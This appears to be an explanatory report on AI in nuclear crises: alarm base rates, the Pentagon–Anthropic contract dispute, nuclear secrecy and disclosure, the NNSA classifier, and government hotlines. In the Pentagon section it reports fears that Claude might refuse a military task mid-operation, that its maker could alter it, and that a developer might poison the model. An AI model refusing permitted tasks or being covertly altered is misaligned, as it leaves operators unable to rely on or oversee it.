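Inspectors who counted a country's military AI models would learn almost nothing about how much work the models were doing, because a model is a file and the country could run one file as ten thousand copies at once. If a treaty allowed each side 100 models, a country could also replace all 100 with better ones overnight without breaking the limit. Diplomats new to AI naturally look for something to count because arms control developed around objects that inspectors could count, mainly warheads and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them.

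"Military" would also be hard to define in the treaty, because an AI model, unlike a tank, can also work as an office assistant. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and, a month later, a deal to supply its model to civilian agencies for a dollar.

Leaders also seem to interpret a numerical gap in AI differently from a gap in weapons. AI Frontiers points out that Germany launched 17 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 to Britain's 29 and still fought the Royal Navy to a draw in 1916. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. With AI, leaders tend to assume that whoever falls behind loses everything, because the country ahead might pull away for good. They may be wrong, but if they believe this, a cable that rates a rival's AI at "85 percent of ours" would cause alarm or complacency based on a number that nobody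 can properly measure.

Diplomats have reason to look for something countable, since chips and data centers are physical and outsiders can estimate how much computing a country has. But outsiders can't tell from this whether the computers are sorting mail or tracking missile launchers. For nuclear matters, commitments about how AI is used, like the one Biden and Xi made, are more promising.

By February 2025, only four of the five main nuclear powers had made political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions, according to the Federation. The four were the United States, China, Britain and France, according to the Washington Post. People can wrongly conclude that Russia has made the same pledge, because Saltini found in 2023 that all five accepted the idea of a human in the loop. Russia's absence matters because the roundtable's participants feared that states would assume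 the worst about a rival's AI, for example that the rival had connected its launch systems directly to its warning sensors. They also thought that China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing AI for its nuclear forces.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that one in a million of the events that a warning system examines is a real attack, and that its sensor detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm for 0.1 percent of harmless events. Only about one in 1,000 of its alarms would be real, although people may assume that an alarm from such a good sensor is almost certainly real.

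Suppose one event in a million is an attack, and a sensor will very probably detect it but also raises an alarm for about one in 1,000 harmless events. Any given alarm is then almost certainly false. A million events would produce about 1,001 alarms, of which one is real, so the chance that a given alarm means an attack is about 0.1 percent. In general, if attacks make up a share *p* of events, and the sensor has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the chance is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

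A second sensor that is just as good and makes its mistakes independently of the first would give a false alarm for about one of the 1,000 harmless events that triggered the first. That leaves one false alarm and one real attack, so the chance that an attack is real when both sensors report one rises to about 50 percent. A third such sensor would raise it to about 99.9 percent.

If the second sensor makes the same mistakes as the first, it confirms all 1,000 false alarms, and the chance of an attack stays at 0.1 percent. If only one in ten of those false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second sensor, it confirms about 100 of them, and the chance is still only about 1 percent.

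Warning centers want confirmation from sensors that work on different principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, because the same error is less likely to affect both. In the false alarm of November 1979, screens in three command posts showed the same attack only because they had all received the same faulty data. Officers discovered the error by checking the satellites and radars. AI can weaken this protection without anyone noticing. If one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, or two programs were trained on the same examples, an unusual event may make both readings wrong. An officer who hears that two sources confirm an attack should ask what could have caused the same error in both.

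The estimate that one event in a million is an attack is a political judgment. If a crisis makes attacks a thousand times more likely, so that one event in a thousand is an attack, a single alarm from the same sensor means a 50 percent chance of attack. Engineers know the false-alarm rate, nuclear staff know whether two sensors can fail together, and diplomats can best estimate how likely an attack was before the alarm. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to strike will therefore misjudge every alarm, even if its sensors are good.

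The numbers here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Real false-alarm rates are secret, and nobody has measured how often warnings turn out to be nuclear attacks, because no warning ever has.

### The Pentagon's missile question

A recent dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began with a question about a hypothetical missile attack. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's rule against autonomous weapons would prevent Claude from helping to stop hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States.

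Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported two versions of Anthropic's answer to the Pentagon. People familiar with the administration recalled Amodei telling the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack, while people familiar with the company's view recalled it offering an exception for missile defense. Anthropic's spokesman called the Pentagon's version "patently false" and said every draft of the company's contract language would have allowed missile defense.

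Accounts of the exchange disagree on its date and the type of missile discussed. Albergotti dates it to early December 2025 and says it concerned hypersonic missiles. A defense official told the Washington Post that it took place in January and concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile. In March 2026, Michael described on a podcast a scenario with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, according to WTOP's *Pentagon's chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). He considered an autonomous response low risk because the weapon would only hit an incoming object in space.

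No public record establishes who is right, and both sides had reasons to remember the conversation as they did. Neither version explains what a language model would contribute to shooting down a missile in 90 seconds, which an engineer would have asked first. Fast, specialized software seems better suited to that job. If Claude would have helped analysts or written code beforehand, a general would have had little reason to call San Francisco during an attack.

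A second misunderstanding followed the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic asked Palantir, a defense contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the model had been used in the raid. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a sign that Anthropic might cut them off. Michael recalled wondering what would happen if the software refused a task in the next operation and put soldiers at risk. He also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model".

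A lawsuit over the dispute made some of the emails public at the end of June. On February 15, Amodei wrote to Michael that some of his company's intent "may have gotten lost" in the exchanges over legal language (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). But the emails do not support the idea that the dispute was all a misunderstanding. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reads them as a fight over who decides how the military uses AI, with Amodei holding to the same two limits throughout. A Pentagon official had made the opposing argument to Albergotti, saying that nobody can run tactical operations by exception.

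After talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, under rules meant to keep foreign adversaries out of national security systems. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, calling the government's record justifying its actions "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). According to MeriTalk, she permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

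A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, on a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

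One disputed technical fact was whether Anthropic could change the government's version of Claude after delivering it. The government eventually dropped its claim that the company could, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges in the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Engineers from both sides could have written down in an afternoon who can alter the software, who must approve an update, and what happens if the model refuses a task. This would not have settled who should set the limits, but Michael's worst fears were partly about what the company could do, and he could have checked that part.

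### Checking a claim before passing it on

Anyone who briefs people outside their own field can catch most of these errors by writing down the claim, its original source, the date on which it was true, and the name of someone in the other field who has confirmed it. The claim has to be specific enough to check, like "a language model drafts the options that the president sees" rather than "AI is dangerous in NC3." The date should be that of the facts, which may be months older than the publication. For example, the Federation's report came out in June 2025 but describes a meeting in February.

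| Claim | Source and date | Who should confirm it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American warning system uses AI | Mishra and Reiner, September 2025 | A warning officer | True of rule-based software; ask separately about learning systems and language models |
| AI models go nuclear 95 percent of the time | Payne, February 2026 | A researcher who knows the rules of the games | True of 20 games out of 21, with no human players |
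| AI cannot work out unfamiliar rules | ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026 | An engineer who uses current models | Out of date by November 2026 |
| All five main nuclear powers have pledged human control | Federation of American Scientists, February 2025 | An arms control diplomat | Four had; ask about Russia |
| Anthropic wanted a phone call before the Pentagon could stop a missile | Albergotti, February 2026 | Someone from each side | Disputed; pass on both accounts |

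Claims about AI capability need rechecking every few months, while a claim about how radar works may stay accurate for decades. The person who confirms a claim should not be selling the product it describes, and should state what would make the claim false, because a busy expert will otherwise approve anything that sounds roughly right. Nuclear staff will sometimes say they cannot comment, and the entry should then read "unconfirmed".

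The routine takes hours or days, so it belongs in the preparation of briefings, exercises and talking points. A duty officer with four minutes to rate a warning will have to rely on what the people present already believe.

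## Deciding what can be shared and with whom

A nuclear officer who declines to comment is usually following a rule, and AI engineers often have rules to follow too. Some of these rules protect facts that would help an enemy, but they also cover facts that both sides would be safer knowing. Anyone trying to reduce misreadings needs a way to tell these two kinds of facts apart.

### What stops people from sharing

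American nuclear weapons data is secret from the moment someone creates it, whereas most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers therefore call nuclear weapons data "born secret". Its legal name is Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The category covers everything about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and about producing the uranium and plutonium for them, unless the government has released it.

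The government has applied the rule to people who never had access to secrets. In 1979 it won a court order that stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had no clearance and had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule can be applied this way. The same question would arise if an AI model worked out a weapon design from textbook physics.

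Much of the information that matters in a crisis, such as radar performance, falls under ordinary classification rules, so an official who can classify a report can usually also approve a version without the sensitive parts.

Secrecy also protects less than people often assume. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment writes that the makers of the atomic bomb knew before the first test that it had no essential secret. Physicists in other countries would work out the principles, so governments have concentrated on controlling nuclear material.

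AI companies keep their training methods and model weights from competitors and thieves, and they have promised users privacy. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that voluntary arrangements for sharing AI information with the government already face hurdles and will probably fall short as the disadvantages of openness grow. Several people at the Federation's February 2026 roundtable argued that Washington cannot manage AI through central secrecy, the way it managed the bomb, because private firms build most of it.

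### The case for staying vague

Governments are also deliberately ambiguous about nuclear weapons. The United States has never promised not to use them first, and Israel has never confirmed that it has any. A rival who knew exactly which act would bring a nuclear response could do everything short of it, so uncertainty forces rivals to be more cautious.

Disclosure can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Suppose a state announces that its warning software depends on two radars and performs badly when many objects appear at once. This might reassure a nervous neighbor in peacetime, but in a war the neighbor's planners would know to jam those radars and launch many decoys. AI adds to the danger because an attacker who has a copy of a model, or knows what data it was trained on, can search in private for inputs that fool it.

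Most of these arguments for secrecy are sound, but they justify hiding weaknesses and thresholds and give little reason to hide the existence of a safeguard. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons, so that troops could not set one off without a code from higher command. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Soviet officials could learn from the speech that a rogue American officer would find it hard to start a war, and it did not reveal the codes.

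Moscow did the opposite with Perimeter, its partly automated launch system of the 1980s, and kept it secret, even though a guarantee of retaliation can deter only people who know about it. One explanation is that Soviet leaders built it to reassure themselves that retaliation was certain, so that they could wait out a doubtful warning. Washington would have been safer if it had also known this.

Describing a procedure can reveal a weakness. If a state discloses that no alarm reaches the president until two kinds of sensor agree, it reassures others, but an attacker also learns that disabling one kind would delay the alarm. Disclosing that an officer checks every software alarm against other evidence would reassure them almost as well and give an attacker much less useful information.

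Describing such a check also doesn't prove it exists, since a government without one could still describe it. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, wrote for the Federation's roundtable that agreements to keep humans central to nuclear decisions are "the lowest-hanging fruit". He expects verification and transparency to need much finer judgment.

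### A sorting procedure

People often treat a whole subject as secret because one part of it is. The procedure below instead assigns each fact to one of four levels: publish, share among vetted experts, pass between governments, or withhold.

1. Break the subject into separate facts, each one sentence long.
2. For each fact, name someone who would act differently in a crisis if they knew it. If there is no such person, leave the fact where it is.
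3. Ask what a capable enemy would do with the fact. Someone whose job is attacking such systems should answer, because the people who built a system tend to underestimate the danger.
4. Find out who has the authority to release the fact. If that person refuses, ask them to write a version that could go out.
5. Choose the widest level at which the fact would help those who need it more than it would help an enemy, and set a date to reconsider.
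6. Before sharing with a small group, write the two or three sentences that will go to the public if word gets out.

For an invented missile warning program, the result might look like this.

| Level | Fact about the program | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | An officer checks each of its alarms against the sensors | It reassures rivals and gives an attacker little |
| Share among vetted experts | How often it fails on each type of test | Engineers need this to improve it, and an attacker would want it |
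| Pass between governments | On Tuesday it mistook your test launch for an attack, and officers dismissed the alarm | The other side may have noticed the reaction, and publicity could cause panic |
| Withhold | The pattern of cloud and sunlight that fools it | An attacker could imitate or exploit it |

In July 2026 Anthropic published two new cryptographic attacks. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk.

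Sharing with vetted experts went less smoothly. On November 16 Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers its results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods used in new American standards because quantum computers should be unable to break them. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the US government also received drafts, and word spread among researchers after a workshop at MIT. By the last weekend of November, people were speculating that an AI company had made modern encryption useless.

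The experts already knew that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. On the Sunday, 21 of them appeared online as the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which offers advice on how to disclose a broken code, but their website had only a notice of a "forthcoming statement". The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on Monday, November 30, the day Anthropic published its papers, and recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

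Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a draft, said publicly that day that he did not think the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. In The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), he asks why Anthropic allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. The experts' two weeks of checking were useful, and Anthropic could have avoided much of the fear by preparing the sentences in step 6.

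India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January 1 since 1992, under a 1988 agreement not to attack them. Neither publishes its list. An enemy could use the lists to choose targets, but both governments evidently think it would be worse for the other to hit a reactor by mistake. Satellites could find most of these sites anyway, so the exchange is weak evidence that states would share more sensitive facts, such as where they store warheads.

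### A filter built without the secrets

Step 4, writing a version that can be shared, is often the hardest. The best-documented recent attempt comes from Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

The two began working together in April 2024 to find out whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. NNSA staff spent a year probing the models in a secure environment. The agency then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic's team, who used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

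The agency could not release secret examples to test the filter, and Anthropic would not hand over its users' conversations, so they used invented questions. Anthropic generated the questions from examples that the agency supplied, ran them through the filter, and sent the agency the results to check against the right answers. There were more than 300 questions, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

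Anthropic reports that the filter caught 94.8 percent of the harmful questions and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Since every error was a missed harmful question, nearly three-quarters of the 300 questions must have been harmful, leaving only about 80 harmless ones. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred would have had about a 45 percent chance of passing that test without an error. In real use, most of such a filter's alarms would be false because almost all nuclear conversations are harmless, just as most of a good missile sensor's alarms are false because real attacks are rare.

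The filter produced some false flags when Anthropic ran it on a share of its real traffic. While nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly classified them as harmless. The filter also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were posing as bad actors and did not know it was running.

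*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), by two researchers at the AI Now Institute, argues that the nuclear field has long had thresholds for acceptable risk, while AI has none that governments have agreed on, and that the public should have a say in setting them. Khlaaf also complained, in a statement from the institute, that "vague claims of capabilities" were replacing proven methods of evaluation. Both criticisms predate the filter and concern military and security uses of AI in general. The complaint about vague claims fits the filter poorly, since Anthropic published exact figures. The argument about thresholds fits better, because about one harmful test question in twenty got through, and only the company and the agency were in a position to judge whether that was good enough.

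The filter is meant to detect people who want help building a weapon. It cannot help a duty officer judge whether a warning is real or a diplomat work out what a rival intends. The method used to build it might still carry over. The people with the secret describe its outward signs, others build a tool from the description, and the first group grades the tool on invented cases. Warning staff could similarly describe the common features of false alarms to the engineers who test new software. This may not work as well, because the features that cause false alarms on a radar could themselves be secret.

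### When the laboratories know first

With the filter, the government had the secret and a company needed part of it. In the autumn of 2026, the roles were reversed. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models, and each found flaws in some of the encryption the internet now relies on. The companies reported these flaws, which were unrelated to the lattice results, to the US government. If they had found a new way to build a warhead, the law would have made it secret at once. No comparable law covers mathematics, so the companies had far more say over what happened next.

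On Wednesday, December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency's guidance told them to find and remove several older methods. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

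Both messages could be true, but readers had to reconcile them without knowing what the companies had found. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quoted specialists who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that even experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

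The companies explained themselves on Saturday, December 5, in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. They disclosed that the underlying mathematics had always contained the weaknesses and that the new standards did not share them. They saw no immediate threat to the public and promised to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

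This is a sensible way to sort the facts. People who run computer systems learned that they should switch and what to switch to, while attackers learned little about how to find the flaws. The main fault was timing, and the week would probably have been calmer if the statement had come out on Wednesday with the NSA's notice. Outsiders also have to take the reassurance on trust, because checking it would require the details that the companies are right to withhold.

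Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree with the government about cryptography research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend theirs. The agency did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The companies announced no suspension and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

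The joint statement mentions only the American government. A foreign government could reasonably wonder whether Washington can now read its messages. Outside a crisis that is an irritation, but in a crisis a government that no longer trusts its military communications may feel pressure to act before it loses control of its forces. A private message about which kinds of system are at risk could ease that fear, but the United States might lose an intelligence advantage by sending it, and the recipient might not believe it.

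### Reporting a mistake without losing a job

People who have just made a mistake often know something nobody else does, and they have the most reason to keep quiet. Civil aviation has a system for dealing with this problem, which was developed in response to a crash.

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach. The crew took this as permission to descend at once, while the controller assumed they would stay high enough to clear the ground. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

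Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report their own errors and near misses. NASA removes names and identifying details, alerts people who can fix the hazard, and puts many of the reports in a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people. If it learns of an unintentional violation by other means, it generally waives the penalty for anyone who reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. People have sent in more than two million reports.

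NASA can do this because it understands flying but cannot take away a pilot's license. A body outside the chain of command, with cleared staff, could do the same for warning crews and the engineers who supply their software. The Federation's roundtable report lists incident reporting among its policy options. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes something similar for AI. It notes that OpenAI rated one model low risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, seven months later, rated another medium risk. When ratings change that fast, a regulator needs to hear about problems soon after they occur.

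Anonymity would be much harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of flight crews work on any given day, but perhaps only one crew was watching a particular screen on a particular night. Many reports also could not go into a public database, because describing how a warning system went wrong would reveal its weakness. The neutral body would have to keep a secret version of each and write a second one for engineers without clearances, as the NNSA did with its list. AI companies would also need legal protection, or their lawyers would advise them to report as little as possible.

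The airline system would be hardest to apply between rival governments. Airlines compete, but they all suffer when passengers are afraid to fly. A government, however, may welcome a blind spot in its rival's warning system. Governments also can't promise immunity to each other's officers.

Even within one country, the protection would have limits. Aviation's rules exclude accidents, so they would probably not have protected the Indian officers who lost their jobs over the missile that landed in Pakistan. The rules would have protected someone who noticed the same fault during earlier maintenance and reported it before the launch.

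Aviation's record is also weaker evidence than it looks. The reports are voluntary, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a mistake happens, and flying has become safer for many other reasons. The best argument for copying the system is that it reveals particular hazards. Warning centers would have plenty to report, judging by the thousands of routine conferences that American crews held in 1979 and 1980. False alarms that officers have already dismissed are probably the easiest place to start, since reporting them would mean admitting to a few minutes of confusion at most.

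## Channels for notices and warnings between governments

Several rival governments have agreed to tell each other about missile launches, some accidents and unidentified objects on radar, though they are unlikely to share a system for admitting mistakes. Diplomats call these messages notifications. American and Russian officers have exchanged them for decades, and Russia sent one during its war against Ukraine. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work.

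### The Washington-Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line, and it opened on August 30. It used teleprinters, machines that send and print typed text, rather than the red telephone shown in films. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Satellites, fax machines and computers have since replaced this equipment, but the line still carries only written messages.

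On the hotline between Washington and Moscow, each side writes in its own language and the receiver translates. A written message gives staff time to check the translation, whereas a leader on the telephone has to react to a hurried interpreter. Operators test the line every hour. As tests, the Americans have sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Russians have sent Chekhov.

The first serious use of the hotline between Washington and Moscow came in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message on the first morning. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later recalled that a duty officer called him to ask what to do with it, because the line ended at the Pentagon rather than the White House. American operators asked their colleagues in Moscow how to address Kosygin. The Moscow operators answered "Comrade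 Kosygin", so President Johnson's reply began that way. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, later heard from Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, that the Soviets had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

On June 8, 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Sixth Fleet sent planes toward it. Soviet ships were watching the fleet and could have mistaken the planes for an attack on Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline what the planes were for, and Kosygin passed this on to Cairo. A notice is especially useful when, like Johnson's, it explains something the other side can already see.

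Two days later Kosygin warned that if Israel did not stop its advance, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military". Thompson confirmed that the word "military" was in the Russian original, and Johnson ordered the fleet closer to Syria. The hotline had carried a threat as accurately as a reassurance, which was still useful because the Americans knew that the threat was Kosygin's and not a translation error.

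### Launch notices and the centers that send them

A 1971 agreement requires the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, any unidentified object detected by their missile warning systems, and any sign of interference with those systems, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The false alarm of November 1979 arguably fell outside this wording, since the sensors had detected no object and nobody had interfered with them. A rule covering any event that led one side to raise its nuclear alert, whatever the cause, would have included the 1979 alarm.

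In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, an idea that Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted. The centers opened the following year, and their staff work around the clock, sending messages in agreed formats. Washington put its center in the State Department. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) reports that a department official directs the center and that the deputy director is a senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force. Moscow put its center in the Defense Ministry, which is much closer to the radar crews than a foreign ministry.

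The centers carry the notices that a 1988 agreement requires. At least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, each side must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the payload will land. The notice stays valid for four days, so a delay for bad weather does not require a new one. Warning officers can then compare a launch with the notice as soon as their satellites detect it.

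On November 21, 2024, Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the Russian center had automatically sent its American counterpart a warning thirty minutes before the launch. The Pentagon confirmed it had received brief advance notice through the centers. Peskov added that Russia had not been obliged to send the warning, and he was probably right. The 1988 agreement covers only missiles launched from submarines and land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometers, and the treaty that had banned shorter-range land-based missiles ended in 2019.

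Russia wanted Ukraine and its supporters to fear the Oreshnik, but it had nothing to gain if American officers mistook the launch for the start of a nuclear attack. The case is good evidence that a notice can get through between governments that support opposite sides in a war. It is much less certain that the notice prevented a misreading, because American officials had expected a launch of this kind, and a single missile flying from southern Russia to Dnipro does not look like an attack on the United States.

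New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the failure to extend it partly on the war in Ukraine and partly on American worries about China's nuclear buildup. The expiry did not end the hotline, the two centers, or the agreements of 1971 and 1988, which are separate from the treaty, as is a 1989 agreement on advance notice of major strategic exercises.

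People have already confused these arrangements with one another. In March 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in New START, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that all notifications had stopped. News agencies reported that Russia would no longer announce its missile tests. The next day Ryabkov explained that launch notices under the 1988 agreement would continue.

The end of New START probably still weakened the centers. The two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the treaty by early 2023, many of them about routine matters such as moving a missile to a repair site. Handling these notices gave the staff daily practice, and launch notices are much rarer.

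China has had a launch-notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has none with the United States, though it gave Washington some advance notice before firing a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Perry World House counts China's July 2026 Pacific test as its third since the 1980s. At their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

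### The warning center that never opened

Launch notices cannot help with an object that neither side launched, or with a fault in the receiving country's sensors. In the 1990s Russia's warning system was decaying. Russia had lost radar sites in newly independent countries and could not replace its satellites quickly enough. American officials worried that these gaps might cause a false warning.

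For a few weeks around the start of 2000, when many people feared that old computers would mishandle the date, Russian and American officers watched for missile launches together at an Air Force base in Colorado. The American sensors detected short-range missiles that Russia was firing at Chechnya, and this caused no alarm.

Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in June 2000 to set up the Joint Data Exchange Center, a permanent site in Moscow for sharing warnings of missile launches. For each launch that its warning system detected, a country would give the time, the general class of missile, the launch area, the direction of flight, and the expected place and time of impact. A Russian officer who saw an odd track could have checked whether the Americans saw it too. Each side would have processed its data before sharing it, which would have protected secrets. But in a crisis, an officer could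 not have been sure whether an empty screen meant that there were no launches or that the other side was withholding data.

The center never opened. Officials argued over whether Russia could tax the American equipment and who would pay for any damage, and then relations worsened over missile defense. In 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to revive the project but never did. Governments routinely settle tax and liability questions when they want something enough, so the dispute suggests that neither side treated the center as urgent.

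### Lines between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries since 2008. The military line is slow because a caller has to give 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also report that American calls went unanswered after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan in 2001. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

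Accounts differ on whether China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Beijing did suspend it, according to *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, UA.News' summary of a South China Morning Post report. Elmgren and Koh write that China never formally suspended it but canceled so many related talks that nobody could use it. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls. The two governments agreed to restore contact that November, but they have used the line little since.

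Direct contact has sometimes worked. In October 2020, American intelligence indicated that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, on October 30 and told him that no attack was coming. They spoke again on January 8, 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Some Republicans accused Milley of treason over the calls, but he told the Senate that they were part of his job and that other officials knew about them. The Americans knew to address the fear of an attack only because their intelligence services had noticed it, and nobody outside Beijing knows how much Li believed Milley.

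In October 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth and the Chinese defense minister, Dong Jun, agreed to set up military channels. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two sides would finish preparing a memorandum on military crisis communication and crisis prevention. A working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and Cynthia Karras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the delegations. UA.News describes this as the group's first meeting and reports that the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. The two militaries had held a first meeting of a crisis communications working group in October 2020, so this was at least their second attempt at such a group.

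### The AI incident channel and its two texts

The AI channel grew out of separate talks that the Treasury led. On September 4, Reuters reported plans for the first official US-China talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead (Chen 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Bessent focused on the channel at meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz 2026).

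Both governments published the result at the end of Xi's visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, compared below.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
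| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

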